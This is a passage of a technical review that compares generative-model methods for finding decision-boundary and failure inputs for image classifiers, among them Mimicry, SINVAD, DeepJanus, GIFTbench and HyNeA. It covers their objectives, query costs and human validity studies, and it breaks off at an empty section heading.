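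For faces of 1024×1024 pixels, the synthesis network has 18 layers, two for each grid size from 4×4 upwards. Normally, all layers receive the same $w$. In style mixing, the program computes $w_1$ and $w_2$ from two random vectors, then uses $w_1$ up to some layer and $w_2$ in the remaining layers. Copying the styles of the coarsest grids (4×4 and 8×8) from one face to another transfers the pose, face shape and any glasses. The styles of the middle grids (16×16 and 32×32) control smaller facial features, the hairstyle and whether the eyes are open, and those of the finest grids mainly control colour and small-scale texture.

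Karras and colleagues also mixed styles during training, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles. When they did this for 90 per cent of the training images, the FID of faces mixed from two vectors fell from 8.22 to 5.11, while the FID of ordinary faces hardly changed.

The mapping network is meant to separate features that a normal distribution would entangle. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. Every $z$ drawn from the normal distribution must give a plausible training image, so the map from $z$ to the image must bend around the missing combination. A straight move in $z$ may then change hair length and sex together. Because $w$ does not have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can undo much of this bending. The separation is imperfect, though. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*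 reports that straight lines between two StyleGAN2 vectors can still pass through deformed images.

### Two earlier uses of mixed images

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) presents AdvMix, which mixes only features that should not affect the label. It keeps the coarse layers of a labelled image and replaces the fine ones. For a smile classifier, for example, it keeps the layers that shape the face and replaces those at 128×128 pixels and above. AdvMix uses gradient ascent to search for fine styles that make the classifier fail, then trains the classifier on the resulting faces with their original labels.

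This raised the accuracy on smiles in CelebA from 90.22 to 92.29 per cent, cutting errors by about a fifth. Randomly chosen fine styles gave 90.36 per cent. The search matters most when the generator rarely produces the difficult cases. In a test with red, green and blue digits, where 99.9 per cent of the generator's training digits were red, a simple classifier reached 85.0 per cent accuracy with the search and 53.6 per cent with random mixing.

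AdvMix requires knowing in advance which layers do not affect the label. That is reasonable for smiles and colour, but a classifier that separates lemons from limes relies on the colours that AdvMix would swap.

The second use deliberately crosses from one class to the other. In *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained a StyleGAN2 on microscope images of two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Their generator turns each class label into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and they made intermediate images from embeddings between the two. They wanted cases with no right answer so they could test a rule that rejects uncertain predictions. The rule accepted at most 0.8 per cent of the artificial slides assembled from these images, compared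 with 71 to 93 per cent of real slides.

The classifier's outputs for 1,000 intermediate images were spread evenly across the range from one cancer to the other. The researchers take this as confirmation that the images are intermediate, but an even spread means that only about a fifth of the outputs were between 0.4 and 0.6. The middle of the generator's range therefore did not match the classifier's decision boundary, and a tester who wants boundary inputs still has to search for them.

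The same group later gave different layers different class embeddings. In one example in *Deep Learning Generates Synthetic Cancer Histology for Explainability and Education*, Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2022) changed an image of a thyroid tumour towards another tumour type. Switching the embedding in layers 4 to 6 made the follicles, the small sacs in thyroid tissue, smaller and more uniform, but did not move the prediction towards the other type. Switching it in layers 7 to 9 did move the prediction, although little changed except the colour and the look of the cell nuclei. Unlike a single blended image, mixing by layer can therefore show which scale of detail a classifier responds to.

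### From a 5 towards a 6

Mimicry leaves the choice of layers to a search. To test the digit 5, it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random $z$, compute the intermediate vector $w_0$ for class 5 and generate the image. Discard it if the classifier under test doesn't predict 5.
2. Find the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. If this is 6, generate an image of a 6 and keep its vector $w_g$.
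3. Create a population of lists $\kappa$, each with one random weight for every layer.
4. For each list, mix the two vectors layer by layer, $w'=\kappa w_0+(1-\kappa)w_g$, generate the image and query the classifier.
5. Score the lists on two objectives, breed new lists from the best ones, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the query budget runs out.

A weight of 1 keeps the 5's layer and a weight of 0 uses the 6's, so lists of only zeros and ones reproduce ordinary style mixing. Weights in between allow smaller changes. In the StyleGAN2 models that Weißl and colleagues use for small images, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. A list with 1 for the first three layers and 0.4 for the next four would keep the outline of the 5 and take most of the stroke detail from the 6.

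If the classifier recognises both images, a boundary input must exist between them. The classifier predicts 5 when every weight is 1 and 6 when every weight is 0. Its probabilities change continuously as the weights fall, so at some point 5 must tie with another class for the highest probability, though that class could be a third digit such as 8. Kang and colleagues' targeted version of SINVAD has no such path between two recognised images.

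Repeatedly halving the interval could locate one of these ties to within 1/32,768 of the interval's length in about 15 queries. Mimicry uses many more queries because it explores which layers to mix. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients.

### Who chooses the target

Weißl and colleagues call Mimicry the first targeted boundary tester for deep learning, although SINVAD, the GAN search by Song and colleagues and the activation search by Dunn and colleagues could already aim at a chosen class. Mimicry adds a rule for choosing the class and can change the target during the search. If the objective is comparing 5 with 6 and 8 overtakes 6 in the classifier's output, the objective switches to comparing 5 with 8. Weißl and colleagues call this a dynamic target, and call a target that stays fixed rigid.

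An untargeted search can use the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, to give it a direction. If the classifier's runner-up for an image of a 5 is 6, the boundary with 6 is a more promising goal than the boundary with 1. Letting the target change during the search also helps it continue when the original target has become hard to reach.

In Mimicry, however, the classifier's output determines the pair of classes, rather than the tester. Suppose a developer suspects that some 0s and 1s have swapped labels in the training data. With Kang and colleagues' method, the developer could search directly from 0 to 1 and compare how often the searches succeeded. Mimicry would examine that boundary only if 1 was the runner-up for a 0. A fixed target would serve this developer better, although more searches would fail or take longer.

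### Balanced between two classes or three

The first of Mimicry's objectives measures how evenly the classifier divides its probability between the seed's class and the runner-up. With $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ for these two probabilities, it is

$$\omega_{\mathrm{dcb}}=\frac{|\hat y_1-\hat y_2|}{\hat y_1+\hat y_2},$$

and lower is better. The general formula allows several rivals, but the experiments use one. The denominator is meant to favour images for which the two classes hold most of the probability.

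To judge the finished images, Weißl and colleagues use a different measure. The boundary distance is the Euclidean distance between the classifier's full output and an ideal output with 0.5 for each of the two classes and 0 for all the others. With three classes, the two measures can rank images in opposite orders:

| Classifier's output | Balance objective | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | √(0² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141 |
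| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.01 / 0.67 = 0.015 | √(0.16² + 0.17² + 0.33²) = 0.404 |

The second image scores better on the objective, even though the classifier is confused among three classes. The denominator cannot prevent this, because when the two probabilities are equal, the numerator is zero, and so is the objective, however little probability the two classes hold. Minimising the boundary distance itself would remove the problem.

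The second objective rewards variety. If $\kappa_A$ is the set of earlier weight lists, $\kappa_P$ the current population and $n$ the number of weights in a list, the search minimises

$$\omega_{d2}=1-\min_{a\in\kappa_A,\;p\in\kappa_P}\frac{\|a-p\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

Two lists of $n$ weights between 0 and 1 can be at most $\sqrt n$ apart, so the fraction never exceeds 1. If the closest two lists have four weights each and differ by 1 in a single weight, the objective is 0.5. The objective is calculated from the weights alone, not from the images. If the 5 and the 6 are both white on black, for instance, changing the weight of the colour layer counts as variety but leaves the picture much the same.

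Mimicry keeps the two scores separate instead of adding them, and searches with AGE-MOEA-2, an evolutionary algorithm for several objectives that relies on dominance. One list dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Suppose three lists score (0.02, 0.80), (0.10, 0.40) and (0.12, 0.50), with balance first and lower scores being better. The second dominates the third, which is likely to drop out. Neither of the first two dominates the other, so the search can keep both the well-balanced image and the unusual one.

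As a side effect, the variety objective pushed most of the final weights close to 0 or 1, so the results resembled ordinary style mixing. When Weißl and colleagues removed the objective on CIFAR-10, the weights were spread more evenly. This is consistent with the geometry, because the points of a box that lie furthest apart are its corners. The variety objective therefore works against the fine control that intermediate weights were supposed to provide.

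### DeepJanus and pairs across the boundary

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and with DeepJanus, which needs no generative model. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, designed DeepJanus to find pairs of similar inputs, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. DeepJanus traces the outline of an MNIST digit as smooth curves with a few control points. Each mutation shifts one point, and DeepJanus then redraws the curves as a 28×28 image.

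For an image $m$, let $e(m)$ be the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. For a pair $m_1,m_2$, one fitness function to be minimised is

$$f_2=\begin{cases}e(m_1)\,e(m_2)&\text{if this is positive},\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $m_1$ scores 0.8 and $m_2$ scores 0.3, so the product is 0.24. A mutation that lowers $m_2$'s score to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.08. Once $m_2$ is misclassified, the fitness stays at −1. The other fitness function rewards pairs whose two images have similar pixels and pairs that differ from those already found.

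Riccio and Tonella use these pairs to judge a whole classifier. A good classifier should fail only on digits that people also find hard to read, while a poor one fails on digits close to ordinary ones. They trained two MNIST classifiers, with accuracies of 99.11 and 84.34 per cent. As expected, the digits that the better one misclassified were further from a standard printed digit. But people assigned 69 of 90 of these digits to the seed's class, so many of the better classifier's errors were still clear mistakes.

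The method depends on a usable description of the images. Tracing works for digits and, with some difficulty, for clothes and house numbers, but not for the photographs in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Results with 15,000 queries

Weißl and colleagues tested a WideResNet-50-2, a standard convolutional network, on each of five data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its accuracy was 81 per cent on CIFAR-10, 81.6 per cent on ImageNet and above 90 per cent on the other three. Each program could make up to 15,000 queries per boundary image and had to produce ten images for each class.

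Mimicry's images had the lowest boundary distances on every data set. All the differences were statistically significant except the one from SINVAD on MNIST ($p=0.283$). The gap was widest on CIFAR-10, where SINVAD did especially badly.

This comparison somewhat favours Mimicry, because Mimicry's objective is close to the measure used to judge it. SINVAD searches for a misclassified image near the seed in latent space, and DeepJanus does not reward more balanced probabilities once a pair has crossed the boundary. Weißl and colleagues attribute DeepJanus's larger distances to its coarse mutations, which may also be true.

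They also report an escape ratio, the share of images for which the seed's class is no longer among the classifier's top two. Lower is better, unlike for Kang and colleagues' class escape rate, which counts successful searches. The times in the table are averages for 15,000 queries.

| Data set | Escape ratio: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Seconds: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
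| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 79 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 77 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 78 | 3.5 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 81 | 4.9 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – | 413 | 7.8 | – |

On ImageNet, 59 per cent of SINVAD's images were too far from the seed's class to give any information about its boundary. SINVAD did not use its full budget there because its shrinking mutations ended the search at the earliest possible point, as they also did on CIFAR-10. The result counts against SINVAD as published, but a version that kept its mutations large for longer might have done better.

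Mimicry is 17 to 24 times slower than SINVAD on the small images and 53 times slower on ImageNet, where its generator has 158 million parameters. A tester also needs a StyleGAN trained on the right kind of image. Weißl and colleagues had to train three of their five StyleGANs, and the table does not include that training time. On MNIST, SINVAD could run more than 20 searches in the time Mimicry takes to run one and get about as close to the boundary, so the only reason to prefer Mimicry there would be the quality of its images.

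The paper's summary also claims an advantage in label coverage, which measures how evenly the boundary images are divided among the possible second classes. The tests show this advantage only over SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and over DeepJanus on SVHN. High coverage isn't always desirable. Weißl and colleagues point out that a 7 can plausibly turn into a 1 or a 5, but hardly into an 8.

### What people recognised

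For the human study, Weißl and colleagues took ten images per program from each data set. About 20 people per data set ticked every class they could recognise in an image, or "not applicable". The table gives the share of answers that included the seed's class (label preservation), the class across the boundary, and any class at all (validity).

| Data set | Program | Seed's class | Class across boundary | Any class |
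|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% |
| | SINVAD | 36.0% | 26.8% | 79.0% |
| | DeepJanus | 69.0% | 9.0% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% |
| | SINVAD | 27.2% | 21.0% | 75.7% |
| | DeepJanus | 26.6% | 20.7% | 81.6% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% |
| | SINVAD | 13.4% | 23.3% | 67.3% |
| | DeepJanus | 32.8% | 7.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% |
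| | SINVAD | 25.5% | 12.0% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% |
| | SINVAD | 24.3% | 6.4% | 70.7% |

On the four sets of small images, people recognised a class in Mimicry's images more often than in the other programs' images. With only ten images per program, each image accounts for ten percentage points, so differences of a few points mean little. Mimicry's lead over SINVAD is more convincing, at about 20 points on all four sets.

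An image near the boundary does not necessarily reveal a fault. When people labelled Mimicry's MNIST images, 46 per cent of answers gave the seed's digit and 42 per cent gave the other digit. People were as divided as the classifier, so its uncertainty was reasonable. In DeepJanus's images, people mostly still saw the seed's digit. When the classifier misclassifies such an image, it has made a mistake, even though the image's boundary distance is larger. DeepJanus is therefore the better choice for finding mistakes on MNIST, and Mimicry is better for mapping the boundary.

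CIFAR-10 shows the opposite pattern for Mimicry. People saw the seed's class in 47 per cent of answers and the other class in only 9 per cent, while the classifier gave both about the same probability. Many of these images therefore indicate a weakness in the classifier, which was also one of the two least accurate. This fits Riccio and Tonella's observation that worse classifiers start to fail on images closer to ordinary ones.

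### Ten classes of ImageNet

The ImageNet test covers only the first ten of the thousand classes (tench, goldfish, three kinds of shark, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen and ostrich), with images reduced to 128×128 pixels. Mimicry's images came close to the classifier's decision boundary, but its advantage in human evaluation disappeared. Its validity was 0.711, compared with 0.707 for SINVAD, and its label preservation was lower, at 0.188 compared with 0.243.

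In at least 46 per cent of answers about Mimicry's ImageNet images, people chose a class other than the two to which the classifier gave similar scores. For MNIST, the figure is at least 8 per cent. Some of the confusion may come from the classes themselves, since many people cannot tell an electric ray from a stingray. The study includes no ratings of real photographs, which would show how much of the confusion comes from the classes.

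Weißl and colleagues offer a different explanation. SINVAD mostly blurs an existing photograph, and at this size a blurred shark is still recognisable as a shark. Mimicry makes a new object with features of both classes, which may not look like anything familiar. If they are right, SINVAD's slightly higher label preservation doesn't mean its tests are better, because a blurred photograph mainly shows how the classifier handles blur. Neither result supports using these programs on large photographs without further checks. Researchers have since used Mimicry as a baseline for testers built on diffusion models.

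### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

A February 2026 study by Merabishvili and colleagues tests whether truncation, their method of moving latent vectors towards the average, makes Mimicry's images easier to recognise. Setting $\psi=1$ leaves the vector unchanged, and $\psi=0.6$ moves it 40 per cent closer to the average. The generator was trained on many examples near the average, so its images there tend to be more realistic but also more alike.

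The study compares two search strategies. The first truncates the seed, takes the classes with the next-highest probabilities as rivals, and style-mixes the truncated seed with each rival in turn. A binary search finds the smallest share of the rival that changes the prediction, and the program rejects the image if it differs too much from the truncated seed. The second strategy, called first-flip, uses only truncation, lowering $\psi$ step by step until the prediction changes.

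The style-mixing strategy can also use an adaptive $\psi$. A fixed $\psi$ truncates every seed by the same amount, whereas the adaptive version starts at 1 and lowers $\psi$ for each seed only until the classifier accepts it as a clear example of its class. This keeps seeds that the program would otherwise discard.

Each setting ran until it had 25 misclassified images. Two people then saw each image with the name of the seed's class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class. "Valid" in this study therefore means that the image keeps the seed's label, so every accepted image is a mistake by the classifier. Diversity is the average perceptual difference (LPIPS) between accepted images, computed from a network's internal features.

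| Data set | Strategy | Accepted, of 25 | Seeds used | Accepted per 100 seeds | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | mixing, no truncation | 11 | 504 | 2.2 | 0.194 |
| | mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 455 | 4.4 | 0.152 |
| | mixing, adaptive | 15 | 161 | 9.3 | 0.252 |
| | first-flip | 19 | 499 | 3.8 | 0.156 |
| Fashion-MNIST | mixing, no truncation | 23 | 431 | 5.3 | 0.240 |
| | mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 392 | 6.1 | 0.166 |
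| | mixing, adaptive | 22 | 169 | 13.0 | 0.214 |
| | first-flip | 25 | 93 | 26.8 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | mixing, no truncation | 13 | 275 | 4.7 | 0.424 |
| | mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 158 | 10.7 | 0.383 |
| | mixing, adaptive | 13 | 255 | 5.1 | 0.421 |
| | first-flip | 16 | 266 | 6.0 | 0.386 |

The acceptance rate on MNIST without truncation was 44 per cent, close to the 46 per cent label preservation that Weißl and colleagues measured. The rise at $\psi=0.6$ is unlikely to be due to chance, although 0.6 was the best of six levels tried. The increase on CIFAR-10, from 13 images to 17, could well be due to chance, and Fashion-MNIST had little room for improvement. Diversity fell on all three datasets, by 10 to 31 per cent.

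The adaptive version largely avoids this loss of diversity because it leaves good seeds unchanged. On MNIST it needed about a third as many seeds as mixing without truncation, and 12 of its 15 accepted images came from rescued seeds. Merabishvili and colleagues explain that rescued seeds tend to lie near the decision boundary already. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive version gained almost nothing, and a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 gave the highest yield, 13.5 accepted images per 100 seeds.

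The paper is inconsistent about which strategy is better. Its abstract says that style mixing finds more faults, but its discussion of results calls first-flip the most efficient. In the table, first-flip was far ahead on Fashion-MNIST, but the best style-mixing setting found more than twice as many faults per seed on the other two datasets. Comparing faults per seed also favors style mixing, because it runs a binary search for each rival, while first-flip needs only one query for each value of $\psi$. Comparing by number of queries would be fairer.

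Truncation alone can change a prediction, although it usually makes images more typical, possibly because the average vector covers all ten classes. Moving a 5 towards that average would then make it less like a 5 and more like an average digit, and the classifier might change its answer before people do. An average over 5s alone should have less of this effect, so it would probably suit the mixing strategy better than it would suit first-flip.

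The human check is also more lenient than the one by Weißl and colleagues, because a person who reads "5" beside a doubtful digit is more likely to see a 5. The images were at most 32×32 pixels, so it is unclear whether truncation would help with the ImageNet classes, where people recognised the seed's class least often.

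## Diffusion models against VAEs and GANs on harder image sets

On ImageNet, people recognised Mimicry's images no better than SINVAD's, and Mimicry's generator may be part of the reason. Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model to measure how much the generator matters. Their five tasks were MNIST digits, SVHN digits, the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and two single ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. 364 people judged the resulting failures.

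### One search with three generators

The evolutionary search used by Maryam and colleagues makes 25 images per round and stops at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds. It adds noise to the latent vectors, starting at one of two standard deviations. To set these for each generator, Maryam and colleagues drew 1,000 latent vectors and took the range from the smallest entry to the largest. The smaller starting value is a ten-thousandth of this range and the larger is a thousandth. For standard normal entries the range is roughly 10, so the noise starts with a standard deviation of about 0.001 or 0.01. The standard deviation doubles after each round without progress.

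The VAEs have between 400 and 1,024 latent entries. The GANs are conditional, with 100 entries for the three sets of small images and 128 for ImageNet, where the generator is BigGAN. The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16,384 entries. Training it from scratch would have taken too much computing power, so the team fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a network and leaves the original ones fixed. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned it separately for teddy bears and pizzas, the only ImageNet classes they tested.

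Each generator made 100 seeds per task, and the search used those that the classifier labelled correctly. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the small step and the second is for the large step. The last column gives the number of failures that people judged both valid and label-preserving, and their share of all failures.

| Task | Generator | Seeds used | Failures | Average rounds | Valid and label-preserving |
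|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 4 / 99 | 245 / 63 | 2 (50%) / 36 (36%) |
| | GAN | 99 | 8 / 96 | 242 / 107 | 5 (63%) / 42 (44%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 44 / 87 | 165 / 27 | 6 (14%) / 12 (14%) |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 33 / 66 | 178 / 27 | 7 (21%) / 8 (12%) |
| | GAN | 84 | 36 / 83 | 182 / 39 | 5 (14%) / 15 (18%) |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 66 / 95 | 131 / 13 | 15 (23%) / 4 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 / 39 | 119 / 20 | 5 (16%) / 4 (10%) |
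| | GAN | 69 | 46 / 69 | 140 / 26 | 4 (9%) / 5 (7%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 78 / 87 | 86 / 14 | 29 (37%) / 37 (43%) |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 / 14 | 14 / 1 | 9 (64%) / 9 (64%) |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 / 85 | 98 / 26 | 23 (27%) / 23 (27%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 86 / 87 | 48 / 7 | 39 (45%) / 46 (53%) |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 / 25 | 13 / 3 | 21 (84%) / 15 (60%) |
| | GAN | 99 | 87 / 99 | 173 / 48 | 36 (41%) / 44 (44%) |
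| | Diffusion | 73 | 71 / 73 | 84 / 13 | 65 (92%) / 63 (86%) |

Two people judged each failure. For the small images, they chose one of the ten classes or said the image showed none of them. For ImageNet, they chose between the expected class, eight classes that the classifier often predicted, "another real-world object" and no object. The shares are somewhat pessimistic because an image counts as rejected if the two judges disagreed about its validity.

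### Better photographs, worse digits

The evidence for diffusion models is clearest on CIFAR-10. With the large step, the diffusion model produced 37 failures that people accepted, compared with 5 for the GAN and 4 for the VAE. The paper's text reports up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as the GAN, but the ratio from its own counts is about seven. On teddy bears, the diffusion model produced twice as many accepted failures as the GAN, and on pizzas it produced 63 to the GAN's 44.

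On MNIST the order was reversed, with 12 accepted failures for the diffusion model and 42 for the GAN. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on colour pictures, adapts poorly to small greyscale digits. On SVHN, the diffusion model's share of accepted failures fell from 23 to 4 per cent with the large step, too large a drop to be due to chance. Their finding of no clear sign that larger steps harm validity or label preservation therefore doesn't hold for SVHN.

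The VAE's high shares on ImageNet are misleading. The classifier correctly classifies 75 per cent of real ImageNet photographs, but it recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas, probably because the VAE had blurred them. Those it did recognise may already have been close to the decision boundary, since the large step needed one to three rounds on average. Maryam and colleagues credit the VAE's smoother latent space for this speed, but blur seems a simpler explanation. Like SINVAD's blurred photographs, these failing images often keep their label but mainly show how the classifier handles blur.

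The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the diffusion method. Stable Diffusion was pre-trained on a huge collection of captioned images before fine-tuning, while the VAEs and GANs were trained only on the target data set. For ImageNet, it was also fine-tuned on one class at a time, whereas BigGAN covered a thousand classes.

Another difference is the guidance scale, which determines how closely a Stable Diffusion image follows the prompt. The team used 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 for the mutated images. During the search, a seed's latent vector would therefore produce a different image even without added noise, and that image would be less tied to the requested class. This may be why the diffusion model produced 44 MNIST failures with the small step, compared with 4 for the VAE and 8 for the GAN.

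### Seconds with a GAN, minutes with a diffusion model

The next table gives the training time and the time to generate one image, both on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. For the diffusion model, the training time covers only fine-tuning.

| Data set | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min; 0.27 ms | 9 min; 0.70 ms | 6.8 h; 0.96 s |
| SVHN | 1.6 h; 4.1 ms | 1.4 h; 1.8 ms | 9.5 h; 1.2 s |
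| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h; 2.5 ms | 7.5 h; 1.7 ms | 6.0 h; 1.9 s |
| ImageNet | 42 h; 12 ms | 15 days; 21 ms | 30 min; 1.9 s |

Diffusion models took over 90 times as long as BigGAN to generate an image on ImageNet, and over 3,500 times as long as a VAE on MNIST. *GIFTbench*, the May 2026 paper by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues that presents the search as a public tool, puts the slowdown at up to ten times, far below these measurements.

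On photographs, the diffusion model yields more accepted failures per seed than the GAN, but fewer per hour. Multiplying the number of images per search by the time per image gives a rough time for each accepted failure. With the large step on CIFAR-10, this is about 26 minutes for the diffusion model and 15 seconds for the GAN. On the two ImageNet classes, it is 10 to 12 minutes for the diffusion model and just under a minute for the GAN. People have to sort through more failures from the GAN, about 14 for each accepted one on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.4 for the diffusion model. At a few seconds per judgement, the GAN is still quicker overall, although a person's time usually costs more than a machine's.

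### Why so many tests use small images and few classes

These results help explain why testers so often use digits or a handful of classes. GASTeN does so for a different reason, which is that its loss defines the boundary as an output of 0.5 between two classes. For searches with a fixed generator, the plausible reasons are poor generators, large latent spaces, too few queries and the difficulty of judging the images.

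A large latent space does not seem to hinder the search. Stable Diffusion's latent vector has at least 128 times as many entries as the GANs' vectors, yet the search needed fewer rounds with Stable Diffusion on every task. The search only has to find some point where the prediction changes, and each mutation moves all the entries at once. The number of entries would matter more if a tester wanted to find the nearest such point, or to cover combinations of latent ranges as CIT4DNN does.

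The searches did not run out of queries on ImageNet either. With the large step, every search succeeded, and the slowest generator took 48 of the 250 rounds on average. The time per query limits the tester instead, since a diffusion search that used its full budget of 6,250 images would take 3.4 hours for one seed.

Generator quality matters much more. With the same search and classifier on CIFAR-10, changing the generator raised the number of accepted failures about sevenfold. But BigGAN could generate images of all thousand ImageNet classes as early as 2018, so poor generators cannot fully explain why the 2025 benchmark covers only two of them.

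The need for human judgement is the other serious limit on testing with harder image sets. The 364 participants judged about 1,800 failures. At that rate, judging 100 failures for each of ImageNet's thousand classes would take about 20,000 people, many of whom couldn't tell the rarer classes apart. Digits avoid both problems because there are only ten and everyone knows them. Researchers may also keep to simpler image sets out of habit. In 2026, Merabishvili and colleagues tested only on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Mimicry, whose approach they used, had already run on ImageNet.

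The GIFTbench tool lets a tester upload any classifier for the supported data sets, but it still offers only teddy bears and pizzas from ImageNet. To demonstrate the tool, Maryam and colleagues show four pictures of pizza that the classifier labelled "trifle". They conclude that the classifier confuses pizzas seen from above with desserts of cream and red berries, and call this a systematic weakness. Four pictures are little evidence for this, and the researchers themselves warn that only validated failures reliably support analysis or retraining.

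### HyNeA adapts the generator for each image

A search needs fewer of these slow queries if it can use the classifier's gradients. In January 2026, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* presented HyNeA, which trains an auxiliary network, the HyperNet, to alter one picture at a time. The classifier guides these changes, whereas some other diffusion-based testers, such as RBT4DNN, take text instructions. *SEFAR* cites an earlier text-guided example, LANCE (2023), which generates variants of images.

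It builds on ControlNet, a 2023 method for steering a diffusion model with a control signal such as a sketch of edges or a body pose. ControlNet makes trainable copies of some of the diffusion model's blocks and adds their output to that of the originals, which stay fixed:

$$z^{(j)}=F_j\big(z^{(j-1)}\big)+\gamma\,G_j\big(z^{(j-1)}+\phi(c)\big).$$

$F_j$ is an original block, $G_j$ is its copy, and $z^{(j)}$ is the picture's internal representation after block $j$. The function $\phi$ gives the control signal $c$ the same shape as the representation. The factor $\gamma$ stands for layers whose weights start at zero, so the copies have no effect until training changes those weights.

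ControlNet learns from a large set of pictures paired with control signals. A tester has no such set, because it would have to contain examples of the failures that the tester hopes to find. HyNeA learns from the classifier's reaction to a single picture:

1. Draw random noise and generate a picture of the chosen class. Discard it if the classifier doesn't recognise the class.
2. Feed the classifier's output into the copied blocks as the control signal, and generate the picture again from the same noise.
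3. Compute a loss on the finished picture. Trace its gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps to the weights of the copied blocks.
4. Adjust these weights slightly and repeat until the prediction changes.
5. Train anew for the next picture.

The loss for a classifier with many classes is

$$L=\|X-X_0\|_F\;-\;\log p_t(X).$$

The first term is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the new picture $X$ and the original $X_0$. The second is the cross-entropy, which falls as $p_t$, the probability of the target class, rises. In a 256×256 colour picture with values between 0 and 1, changing all 196,608 values by 0.01 adds 4.4 to the first term, while raising $p_t$ from 0.01 to nearly 1 lowers the second by 4.6. The loss therefore allows only modest changes to the whole picture.

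The method needs the classifier's weights and a lot of memory, because the gradient passes through every denoising step. It may also produce adversarial examples, since combining a classifier's gradients with a limit on pixel changes is a standard way to make them. The diffusion model should make it hard to add arbitrary speckle, but the copied blocks are flexible and may still exploit quirks of one classifier. The team had three ImageNet classifiers but does not report testing each one's failures on the other two.

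### Fewer queries on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments covered ten classes: goldfish, three kinds of shark, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen, teddy bear and pizza. The three classifiers were WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and ViT-L-16. HyNeA used REPA-E, a 2025 diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The comparison includes Mimicry and the diffusion version of GIFTbench, which could generate only the teddy bear and pizza classes. The table gives the range of averages over the classifiers.

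| Program | Predictions changed | Escape ratio | Queries per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 0 | 17–25 | 64–98 |
| Mimicry, altered objectives | 82–95% | 0.12–0.52 | 2,485–2,529 | 109–121 |
| GIFTbench, diffusion | 100% | 0.75–0.84 | 282–700 | 190–213 |

The escape ratio here is the share of final images that the classifier assigns to a class outside its top two for the original image. GIFTbench accepts any wrong class, so its high ratio is not a defect. Query counts understate HyNeA's computation, because each of its queries also requires a backward pass through the whole diffusion process. HyNeA took 11 to 47 per cent less time than Mimicry, a much smaller reduction than the hundredfold difference in queries suggests.

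Twenty people judged the pictures, each seeing one of two batches. They recognised the original class in 79 per cent of cases for HyNeA, 46 per cent for GIFTbench and 29 per cent for Mimicry. They rated realism at 0.75, 0.44 and 0.39 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GIFTbench figures come from only four pictures, two per batch. In the much larger benchmark, with the large step, people recognised the right class in 56 per cent of the diffusion model's valid teddy bear pictures and 86 per cent of its valid pizza pictures.

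The HyNeA paper attributes GIFTbench's corrupted pictures to its mutations. Stable Diffusion is designed for latent vectors that look like normal noise, and the squared length of a normal vector with 16,384 entries exceeds about 16,800 only one time in a hundred. Raising the variance of the entries by 2.6 per cent is therefore enough to push a typical vector past that limit, and every mutation adds some variance.

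However, the printed calculation treats the step size as the variance of the noise. Maryam and colleagues multiply standard normal noise by the step size, which makes it the standard deviation. A step of 0.01 therefore adds a variance of only 0.0001, and a vector would need about 260 mutations of that size to leave the familiar region, not the three given by the printed formula. Drift is still possible when a search stalls, because after the step has doubled four times, to 0.16, a single mutation adds about 2.6 per cent to the variance.

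### Mimicry with different objectives

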